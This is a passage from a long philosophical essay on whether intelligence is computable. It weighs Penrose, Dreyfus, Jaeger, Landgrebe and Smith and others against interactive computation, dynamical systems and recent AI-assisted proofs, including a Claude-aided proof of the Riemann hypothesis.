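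In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. But such emission ends within billionths of a second and does not involve the large superpositions that Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires. In another experiment that year, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without quantum computing.

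Physicists have also looked for signs that gravity causes quantum states to collapse. In 2021 an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy failed to find the faint radiation that the simplest version of the theory predicts. Penrose's own version doesn't necessarily produce this radiation, so his version remains possible.

Even a long-lasting superposition in the brain would not establish Penrose's conclusion. Quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines, so the collapse itself would have to be uncomputable, and there is no experimental evidence that it is. Chalmers adds that the theory doesn't explain consciousness either, since it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computations should.

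### What AI mathematics adds

Penrose also doubted on more practical grounds that mathematical insight is an algorithm. He found it extremely hard to see how natural selection, or deliberate work on AI, could produce an algorithm good enough to match human mathematical understanding. He argued that our ancestors were not selected for skill at advanced mathematics, so natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be uncomputable.

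Recent AI systems are strong evidence against this part of his case. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. A week before the release, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

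According to Alpöge's announcement, he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and led the work to the right analogous situation for the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof needed something to play the role of multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated, which is hard to define for whole numbers. The ideas from the simpler setting led them to try a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which mimics multiplicity, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge had little mastery of some of the mathematics. He published the proof before he fully understood it, and only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

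The proof has 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct, after several independent programs checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

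It is hard to separate Claude's insight from Alpöge's. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects, in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, that Alpöge's success reflects both his skill with AI systems and his access to better models and more computing power. But Claude had already made progress with less guidance. Anthropic reported that in August, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. So at least some mathematical insight can come from a program.

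The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement that Penrose's argument is about. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson designed a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. No one yet knows whether it halts.

None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose directly. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean's formal system, so it is not a Gödel sentence for that system. Lucas also accepted in 1961 that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, because his argument needed only one thing that a machine could not do.

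Programs can, however, do what Lucas describes as standing outside a system and seeing that its Gödel sentence is true. A program using the axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and can then prove its Gödel sentence. It cannot do the same for set theory without a further assumption. The checks on the Riemann proof have the same limitation. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof, but that proof assumes set theory. Human mathematicians assume it too, and they trust it for informal reasons, such as long experience without a contradiction. For their arguments to work, Lucas and Penrose need a case in which people can know that a system is consistent but no program could, and neither has found one.

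## What the Turing machine leaves out: interaction, time and the body

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and no program can. Other critics object only to the fourth claim, that the Turing machine is the right model of intelligence. They can accept that a computer might one day do everything a person does and still think that Turing's model leaves out most of what makes this possible.

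Anyone who uses the Turing machine to describe intelligence makes five assumptions:

1. Information comes in discrete symbols.
2. The whole input is on the tape before the machine starts.
3. The task is a function with one output for each input, and the machine stops once it has produced that output.
4. Time costs nothing, so a late answer is as good as a prompt one.
5. The machine's work has no effect on its surroundings.

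### Driving across town

The assumption about discrete symbols does little harm for a person driving through busy traffic. The distance to the car in front varies continuously, but no driver can judge it to the nearest centimetre, and a digital sensor can easily measure it more exactly than the driver's eyes can.

The assumption of a complete input fails for driving, because nobody can give a driver a list of everything that will happen on the road. *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, by the computer scientists van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, explains that the classical model also requires the same fixed program to handle every input and the machine to erase everything before its next run. This doesn't fit a driver, who remembers yesterday's roadworks on today's trip.

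A drive also has no single output. We could treat everything the driver sees as the input and every movement of the wheel and pedals as the output, but what the driver sees depends on those movements.

Time matters because an answer can come too late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second, so a driver who takes three seconds to decide to brake has already gone 42 metres. Complexity theory counts a machine's steps, but it is mainly about how their number grows with the size of the problem, not whether a particular answer arrives before the car reaches the crossing.

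Finally, drivers change their surroundings. Each turn of the wheel alters the view, and the people behind react to brake lights. Petters and Jung borrow a distinction from Matthew Schlesinger and Domenico Parisi between offline sampling, in which a system's responses don't affect what it receives next, and online sampling, in which they do. A driving program that learns from recorded film is sampling offline, because the film stays the same however badly the program steers. In a real car, one second of slightly wrong steering can put the program in a position that the film never showed.

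### Sloman's two lines of machines

Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, rejects the common view that the Turing machine is directly relevant to AI. He traces computers to two lines of development much older than the Turing machine: machines that automate physical processes, such as looms that weave patterns from punched cards, and machines that perform abstract operations, such as mechanical calculators. Computers combine the two, and Sloman argues that most of what AI needs from them has nothing to do with Turing machines.

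Sloman compares computers with animal brains using distinctions that software engineers already make informally. One is between energy and information. A car gets its energy from fuel and its information about where to go from the driver. Another is between ballistic control, where nothing corrects an action once it has started, as in throwing a ball, and online control, where corrections continue throughout, as in steering round a bend. He also separates external operations, such as braking, from internal ones, such as recalling the route, and distinguishes several kinds of autonomy and self-awareness. Cruise control, for example, holds a speed that someone else chose, while a driver chooses the destination and may notice that they are too tired to go on.

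None of these abilities needs an unlimited tape. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), Sloman argues that the Turing machine provides the only well-defined notion of computation, but that this notion is too general to explain minds. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are not even processes. The full list of steps in an addition, for example, is an abstract structure in which nothing happens. Sloman would start instead from machines with many internal states that vary independently and affect one another. Some of these states work like beliefs and others like desires. A driver's belief that the road is icy can change separately from the desire to arrive on time, and together they determine the car's speed. A Turing machine could record both on its tape, but the model itself doesn't distinguish beliefs from desires.

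Sloman is right about the tape, but "irrelevance" is too strong. Universality also involves programmability, which a driver shows by reading and following instructions for a diversion. The universal Turing machine shows clearly how a fixed mechanism can have this ability.

### Interactive computation

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in 1997 that no algorithm can drive home from work, because an algorithm takes no new input while it runs and so can't respond to what happens on the road. He concluded that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

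Dina Goldin, who worked with Wegner, made this claim more exact with "persistent Turing machines". A persistent machine takes one input at a time from an endless stream, computes a reply, and keeps its memory for the next input. If *i*ₜ is input number *t*, *o*ₜ is the reply and *m*ₜ is the memory afterwards, then

(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ) = *f*(*i*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁)

where *f* is a function that an ordinary Turing machine computes.

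Suppose two lamps, both off, each have a button. Pressing one button always leaves its lamp on, while pressing the other switches its lamp between on and off. After one press both lamps are on, and only a second press reveals the difference. We can therefore tell the lamps apart if we describe their responses to a stream of presses, but not if we describe only their responses to one press from the starting position. Goldin's claim that interactive machines are more expressive than Turing machines is correct in this sense.

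This doesn't mean they compute anything uncomputable. The equation describes a computable step that the machine repeats. Given a log of every input a driving program has received so far, a Turing machine can start with the initial memory, apply *f* to each input in turn, and find the program's next command. Replaying the whole log for each command would be wasteful, but it would produce the same commands.

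In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson calls Wegner and Goldin's objection a "simple misunderstanding" and parodies it. A Turing machine with a toaster attached can make toast, which Turing's original machine cannot, but it computes no new function. ERCIM News' *When Turing Meets Milner* gives the sensible version of the objection, which is that a computer can fly an aeroplane and a Turing machine cannot, since an autopilot reacts to weather that nobody knew about in advance. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the ability to react to new input counts as extra computing power.

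Any uncomputable output from such a system has to come from its input. For example, a machine that only copied an endless record of a radioactive sample's decays would almost certainly print an uncomputable sequence.

### Machines that people keep upgrading

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that interaction alone does not make a system more powerful than a Turing machine. In *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001), they argue that an interactive system can exceed Turing machines if people also keep changing it in ways that no program could predict. They have in mind something like a personal computer whose owner occasionally switches it off, installs new hardware or software, and switches it on again with its data intact.

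Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann model these upgrades as "advice", a string of symbols that the machine can look up. The advice may depend on how long the machine has been running but not on the input it has received. They also limit how fast the advice can grow, so that it can't contain the answers to all present and future problems.

Even short advice can greatly extend what a system can compute. Suppose the input stream lists the descriptions of all Turing machines, from the shortest to the longest, and the system must report whether each machine stops when given its own description. No Turing machine can get every answer right. For each length *n*, let the advice be the description of the length-*n* machine that runs longest before stopping on its own description. The running time of this advice machine serves as a time limit, as the busy beaver function does. The system runs the listed machine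 and the advice machine in parallel, and answers yes if the listed machine stops no later than the advice machine, and no otherwise.

The advice is only *n* symbols long, but no program can find it for every *n*.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen offer the internet as a realistic example of a system that changes unpredictably, but they say nobody could use its extra power to solve an undecidable problem. Somebody would have to supply the right advice, just as somebody would have to set the infinitely precise weights in Siegelmann's networks. The extra power also depends on endless upgrades, because engineers could build any finite number of them into the machine from the start. An ordinary program could therefore still match a driver who learns new traffic rules every year for a lifetime.

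### Minds that do not halt

In *Are Minds Computable* (2011), Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, applies the argument about interaction to minds. He argues that universal Turing machines are closed, because the initial tape and program fix the result, and that they give an output only once they halt. A mind constantly receives new input and does not stop after computing a function, so he concludes that they cannot compute minds. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had drawn a similar conclusion and looked to quantum mechanics for an alternative, but Gershenson thinks ordinary interaction is enough.

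The point about halting is weak. Turing's machines of 1936 were meant to print digits forever, and one can read the early digits while the machine is still running. The model is closed, but Gershenson grants that a universal machine could simulate several interacting machines if someone specified their interactions exactly. His difficulty is that we usually learn what the interactions were only afterwards. We therefore can't predict the whole drive in advance, but this doesn't stop a program from computing a good response to each event when it happens.

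Gershenson also accepts that today's computers, although based on universal Turing machines, already interact with the world and can run without halting. Modelling minds therefore needs no new hardware. He asks programmers to build systems that events can interrupt and modify as they run, and whose purpose is to keep interacting rather than to deliver a set of results. Agents built on language models already work partly this way. Each call to the model ends with an output, but the surrounding program can keep supplying new events and acting on the replies.

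### What a designer needs to know

Petters and Jung list seven features that matter in models of the mind and that the basic Turing machine lacks:

- interaction with the outside world
- several processes running at once
- processes that continue forever, as in an operating system
- operation in real time
- richer input, such as readings from sensors
- true randomness
- routines that examine the system's own processing

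They hold that none of these features changes which functions a system can compute, but that each changes what a designer can express in it. Two driving programs might compute the same function from camera images to commands, one in a tenth of a second and the other in ten seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 1.4 metres before the first program issues a command and 139 metres before the second does.

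Two machines can behave differently even when their complete lists of possible inputs and outputs are the same. A standard example comes from the theory of concurrent processes, which Robin Milner helped to found. One drinks machine takes a coin and lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Another takes a coin and then enables only one of its two buttons, at random. Both machines allow exactly two sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee, so they are equivalent in the classical theory. But a customer who wants tea can't get it from the second machine about half the time.

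Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022) complain that analyses of interactive computing focus on whether the new models are formally equivalent to the old ones. They would rather ask which mechanisms allow a machine to interact. One mechanism is the interrupt, a signal that makes a processor suspend its current work to handle something urgent. A car's computer can use an interrupt to start emergency braking in the middle of a route calculation.

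These are good reasons to reject the fourth claim for a task like driving. A designer who knew only the function from inputs to outputs would not know how quickly the system has to respond, which events should interrupt it, or how its actions affect what it receives next.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in the 1990s and proposed that thinking is not computation in the ordinary sense. He described thinking with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how quantities change together over time. His main example is a device for controlling steam engines, which Wheeler (1993) examines in detail in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*.

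A steam engine's flywheel drives machinery and has to turn at a constant speed, although the workload and the boiler pressure keep changing. In James Watt's governor, the flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the pistons. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

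We can describe the arms with a differential equation:

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, Ω is the spindle's rate of rotation, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* measures friction. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. If the spindle turns at a steady speed fast enough to lift the arms, they settle at the angle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34° if the spindle turns once a second, and at about 55° if it turns 20% faster.

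Van Gelder contrasts this with a governor that computes:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate the valve adjustment that this requires, and make the adjustment.
4. Go back to the beginning.

The computational governor has separate parts that pass each other numbers representing speed and pressure, and it measures, calculates and acts in turn. Watt's governor has no such stages. Its arm angle and the engine's speed affect each other at every moment. Van Gelder calls this coupling, and he thinks it describes people in a changing environment better than a cycle of measuring and calculating does. Keeping a car in its lane is a plausible example, since the driver's eyes and hands and the car's position all affect one another continuously.

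One could object that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, so Watt's governor computes after all. Wheeler reports van Gelder's replies that the angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect of it, and that the two match only when the engine runs steadily, whereas the governor matters most when it doesn't. Neither reply is convincing, because a speedometer needle also lags behind sudden changes, and helps cause the car's speed whenever a driver looks at it and slows down, but it still represents the speed. Wheeler argues more convincingly that even a much simpler computational governor would measure, compute and act in separate steps, which Watt's does not.

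The dynamical approach has also had some success with human behaviour. In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they went faster, their fingers suddenly switched to moving in mirror image. Kelso and his colleagues modelled this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

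dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

In this equation, φ = 0° is the mirror pattern and φ = 180° is the parallel pattern. The parallel pattern is stable only if *b*/*a* is more than a quarter, and in the model this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. When it drops below a quarter, the fingers switch to the mirror pattern, and the model needs no separate decision step to produce the switch.

A computer can solve both equations approximately by advancing them in very small time steps. Van Gelder accepts that most, if not all, of the dynamical systems relevant to the mind can probably be computed this way. He denies that this makes them digital computers, just as simulating a storm doesn't make the storm a computer. His proposal therefore challenges the fourth claim but not the first.

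A simulated governor can't control an engine by itself, because Watt's device works through the weight of its balls and the length of its arms. Peter Denning similarly says Turing was wrong to believe that intelligence can exist without a body. But a digital controller with a speed sensor and a motor on the valve can do the same job as Watt's governor. A car's cruise control works much like van Gelder's computational governor, repeating its cycle many times a second. The need for a body is therefore a reason to give a computer sensors and motors, but it doesn't show that the computer must be able to compute more.

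Watt's governor is also a poor model of thinking about absent things. It responds to the engine it is attached to, whereas a driver who hears on the radio that a bridge is closed can plan a route around it from miles away. A more complex dynamical system could store that information, but the closer it came to keeping a map and comparing routes on it, the more it would resemble a computer. Equations like the governor's suit the lane-keeping part of driving much better than the route planning.

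## Whether living agents do something no program can

A driver notices the few things that matter among the thousands in view, and chooses the destination. Some philosophers and biologists believe that no program can do either, however good its sensors and motors are. They don't share Penrose's belief in uncomputable physics, and their arguments don't depend on Gödel's theorem.

### Rules about when rules apply

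The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus started this line of criticism in the 1960s. He opposed a hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. As Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus explain it, the hypothesis is that a brain and a suitably programmed computer both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Researchers who accepted this tried to write down common sense as facts and rules.

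*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) gives the example of a program that has to understand a story about birthday presents. The program might need the rule that people don't want two things of the same kind, but the rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have their own exceptions, since a child may already have too many marbles, and one giant cookie may be enough for most people. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had thought that about 100,000 facts would cover common sense. A generation later he considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

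Adding rules for recognising the exceptions leads to a regress, which Dreyfus took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants might mention leaves, bark and the colour green, and a program would then need rules for recognising those. Dreyfus (1998), in *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98*, points out that this has to end with things that one recognises without any rule. But if one can recognise green without a rule, perhaps one can recognise a plant without a rule too. His argument against AI then runs as follows:

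1. To act sensibly, a program needs rules about what matters in a situation.
2. Whether such a rule applies depends on the context, so the program needs further rules for applying it.
3. This never ends unless the system at some point recognises what matters without a rule.
4. People can do that, but a program can only follow rules.
5. No program can therefore have common sense.

Chess is a poor test of this argument because its rules settle in advance what could matter, but early defenders of AI often cited chess in reply. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long rebuttal by the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert, has the heading "Nor Can Dreyfus" after the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess".

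Language models are a much better test, and they routinely handle examples like the marbles and cookies without anyone giving them a list of exceptions. During training, a model processes a vast number of sentences in which owning one thing does or doesn't make a second one unwelcome. The relevance scores in its attention step then vary with the context.

The claim that a program can only follow rules is therefore ambiguous. The rules a language model follows are rules of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The hardware carries these out without needing further rules about when to apply them. The regress is a problem only for a program that relies on explicit rules about presents or plants.

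Dreyfus was right about those programs. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." But a neural network running on an ordinary computer is also a program, so he did not show that common sense is beyond programs in general. His diagnosis of their failure was also too broad. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus partly blamed the assumption that inner representations guide intelligent behaviour. Language models represent information as vectors and still respond to context.

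A defender of Dreyfus could say that these models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text. Children also learn much of theirs from other people, but the objection is a good reason to test models where no text explains what matters. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on them show considerable ability, though the games are much more orderly than a kitchen or a street.

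Dreyfus also thought that relevance depends on what people need. He devoted a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) to this idea, and some biologists have since made it central to their case.

### Organisms that make themselves

A living cell continually makes itself, a process biologists call "autopoiesis". Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. Transport through the membrane maintains those conditions, and metabolism produces both the membrane and its transport proteins. Each process depends on the others, and the cell dies if this loop breaks down.

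Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms have goals of their own because they produce themselves. A cell has to keep working to survive, so some things are good for it and others are bad, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A program has nothing comparable at stake, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. Jaeger concludes that AI only mimics intelligence.

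Jaeger's later work with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and others concentrates on "relevance realization", the process of turning an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture this process. For example, a program searching for a way to help someone locked out of their house needs a set of features to consider, such as windows, neighbours and spare keys. Choosing those features is another search problem, which needs its own set of features, and so on.

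Put together, the argument is:

1. General intelligence includes working out which problems are worth solving.
2. A problem is worth solving only for a system with goals of its own.
3. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
4. Programs do not make the machines they run on, and people supply their goals.
5. No program can therefore have general intelligence.

The regress of search problems doesn't show that living agents do something no program can, because it would affect organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues say that even a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins. But it does so with evolved mechanisms, without first searching for the relevant features, and training can end the regress for a program in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues also say that a formal method always leaves something out. That is probably true, but so do people, whom they describe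 as limited beings in a world that exceeds their grasp.

The premise that an agent needs its own goals to find worthwhile problems is also doubtful. An engineer may work entirely on a client's goal and still discover which difficulties deserve attention. AI systems now do some of this. Claude's new result about the zeta function came from an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a person had chosen the general goal but not that result.

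The link between self-production and goals is the most original part of the argument, and it plausibly explains why anything matters to a bacterium. It explains less about people, who skip meals to finish a novel and sometimes die for a cause. Such goals may have grown out of the drive to survive, but they can now conflict with it, so a goal can belong to someone without serving their self-maintenance. Natural selection also arguably gave organisms their basic goals, much as training gives a program its goals. Jaeger would answer that a programmer is an outside agent with purposes and selection is not. This difference in origin is real, but it isn't obvious why it should limit what a system can do.

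Finally, programs depend on hardware that people make, but this is not a limit of computation. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, citing John von Neumann's self-reproducing patterns on a grid of cells. A robot factory that repaired and rebuilt all its own parts would go beyond simulation. Jaeger considers such a factory extremely difficult to build because it would need far more flexible materials and a computer without the usual separation between hardware and software, but these are engineering obstacles.

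Jaeger also cites the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a computer simulation of an organism must be incomplete because an organism's processes depend on one another in a circle. Circular dependence alone doesn't make something uncomputable, so Rosen's argument needs a further reason why organisms are different. In the equations *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = *x*/2, for example, each number depends on the other, but a program can still approximate the solution. It can start with *y* = 0, which gives *x* = 1 and then *y* = 0.5. If it keeps repeating the two calculations, the values approach *x* = 4/3 and *y* = 2/3.

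### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a more specific example of what programs supposedly cannot do. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another. An engine block heavy enough to hold down paper, for example, may not have corners sharp enough to break a coconut.

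Roli and colleagues then argue that an algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories its programmers gave it. A planning program could discover the coconut trick, but only if it already had the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only as their studs allow. A person with sticky tape and a knife can ignore the studs. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", meaning no program can improvise a solution from whatever is to hand.

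This is a fair criticism of the planning programs they describe, but it doesn't apply to every algorithm. A program can work with very general categories. A physics simulator, for example, deals with shapes, masses and strengths, and its code need not mention coconuts. Given 1,000 household objects, a program could simulate a collision between every pair, 499,500 in all, and report which collisions break a coconut. Similarly, a language model works with a fixed set of tokens, but those tokens can spell out any use that anyone has ever described.

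Roli and colleagues could reply, correctly, that a simulator leaves out some properties of real objects, and that a program confined to the simulator would never discover them. But a robot with a camera and an arm can try things on real objects, and the results depend on the objects as well as on the program.

The lack of a complete list of a screwdriver's uses is not a serious obstacle for programs either. Even if no program could list them all, just as none can list all the programs that never halt, a program could still find new ones, and no person finds more than a finite number.

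Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI agent's inputs completely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from its own internal history. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights and context are such a history. The objection is sound, because two models with different training can answer the same question differently, and an agent with a memory can answer it differently on different days.

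### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion as Jaeger by a different route. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which in shortened form is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
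2. The brain is a complex system, meaning one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed range of possible states.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough to emulate it.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and in *Why machines will still not rule the world* they say they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once its equations are known. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting conditions. A quantum simulation of a brain, for example, would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. So they argue only that people could never find the right program, which leaves open whether human intelligence is computable.

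Their essay bases the modelling claim on "non-ergodicity". In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases at one time differs from the average for a single case over a long time. Suppose a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If each player starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence.

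Machine learning relies on a related assumption, that a system will face the same kind of data in use as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption never holds in human life, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

The gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling. A short program can calculate that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically see it grow by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is much simpler than real complex systems, but then their argument must rest mainly on some other feature of those systems. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that a learner will fail. People learn from the past too, and nothing guarantees that their habits will suit the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains respond well to new situations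 "without any preparation", but evolution and years of childhood provide a great deal of it.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes two main objections. One is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what people cannot currently do with what is logically impossible. They offer no proof about complex systems comparable to the one for the halting problem. Instead, they survey the existing kinds of model, find them inadequate, and cite eminent physicists who doubted that better mathematics would come. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic".

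Rapaport's other objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of a brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." There is no standard brain to copy, and human abilities vary widely, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that the cars should be judged on whether they have fewer serious accidents.

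Language provides a test of this dispute. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond suitably in any conversation. Language models, which were built without modelling a brain, have not met that standard perfectly, but they converse well enough to make its relevance doubtful.

Landgrebe and Smith respond that the tests of these models are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. It also audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The memorised answers undermine high scores, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse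 than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that the ability is absent.

They predict that if evaluators keep supplying material that models have not seen, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. They published this on 9 October 2026. Six weeks later Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and no training data could have contained it. The proof is hard to reconcile with a general inability to go beyond the training data, although a person contributed to it and one success doesn't show that machines can cope with everything new.

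### A claimed proof that algorithms cannot innovate

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities there. They then state a theorem that no algorithm can show functional capabilities other than those it had initially, or combinations and permutations of them. They conclude that no AI model can be truly creative in science, art, sport or any other field.

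Under the definition, a capability is new if nobody in the field had it before, whereas under the theorem it is new if the algorithm did not already contain it. A program could contain, in some sense, a method that nobody knows about, and running the program would then give the field something new. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't show that algorithms fail to meet the definition.

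Whether the theorem holds also depends on what "already present" means. If it covers only what a program can do when it starts, the theorem is false. The small transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained could not copy strings when their weights were random, but they could after training, which was entirely algorithmic.

If "already present" covers everything a program would do given any input it might receive, the theorem is true but trivial. By that standard, the ability to copy strings was already present in the untrained network together with its training procedure. A newborn's brain would likewise contain every capability the child could later acquire through experience, including any discoveries, so Newton's invention of calculus would not count as creative. To exempt people, one would have to show that brains do something no algorithm could do in the same circumstances, which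 is the point in dispute.

The exception for combinations is also very broad. It covers everything computable, because every computer program is a combination of a few elementary operations. It covers every proof too, since a proof is an arrangement of symbols from a fixed alphabet.

A theorem about programs sounds similar. A program that receives no input can't produce anything whose Kolmogorov complexity is greater than the program's length. But this hardly restricts discovery. A fairly short program could go through every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. That proof would therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, even though mathematicians haven't found it in more than 160 years. Such a discovery is hard because of the search, which would take this program unimaginably long.

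The definition is also an odd standard for human-level intelligence. Most people never unlock a new capability in any field of study, yet they are generally intelligent.

### Behaviour, agency and understanding

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness by level, and objections at one level dispute that computable relations between inputs and outputs could be enough. The arguments about living agents can usefully be divided in a similar way, because most of them combine a prediction about behaviour with a claim that behaviour could neither confirm nor refute.

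| Argument | What AI results can test | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Whether a system picks out what matters in unfamiliar situations | Whether anything matters to the system |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Whether a system can turn a vague situation into a useful problem | Whether its goals are its own |
| Roli and colleagues | Whether a robot finds new uses for objects | Whether the robot wants anything |
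| Landgrebe and Smith | Whether a system copes with material unlike its training data | Whether anyone could model a whole brain |
| Mappouras and Rossides | Whether a system gives a field a new capability | Whether that capability was "already present" |

The predictions have done badly so far, although nobody has tested improvisation with real objects as thoroughly as mathematics or programming. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still names the ability to judge which problem is relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Evaluators could test that by giving a system a budget and a broad research field, then asking experts to judge the problems it chooses without telling them who or what chose them.

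If a system did well, Jaeger could still call it mimicry. Whether he would be right depends on what agency is. A simulated storm produces no rain and a simulated cell makes no real proteins, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Rapaport argues that cognition is like calculation because it consists in processing information, so an emulation of cognition can be the real thing. Jaeger thinks agency is more like metabolism because it depends on a body that can die. Rapaport's view of problem-solving is compatible with Jaeger's view of agency. If both are right, a program could do everything that general intelligence of human breadth requires and still have nothing at stake in whether it succeeds.

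## Intelligence defined over all computable tasks, and its cost

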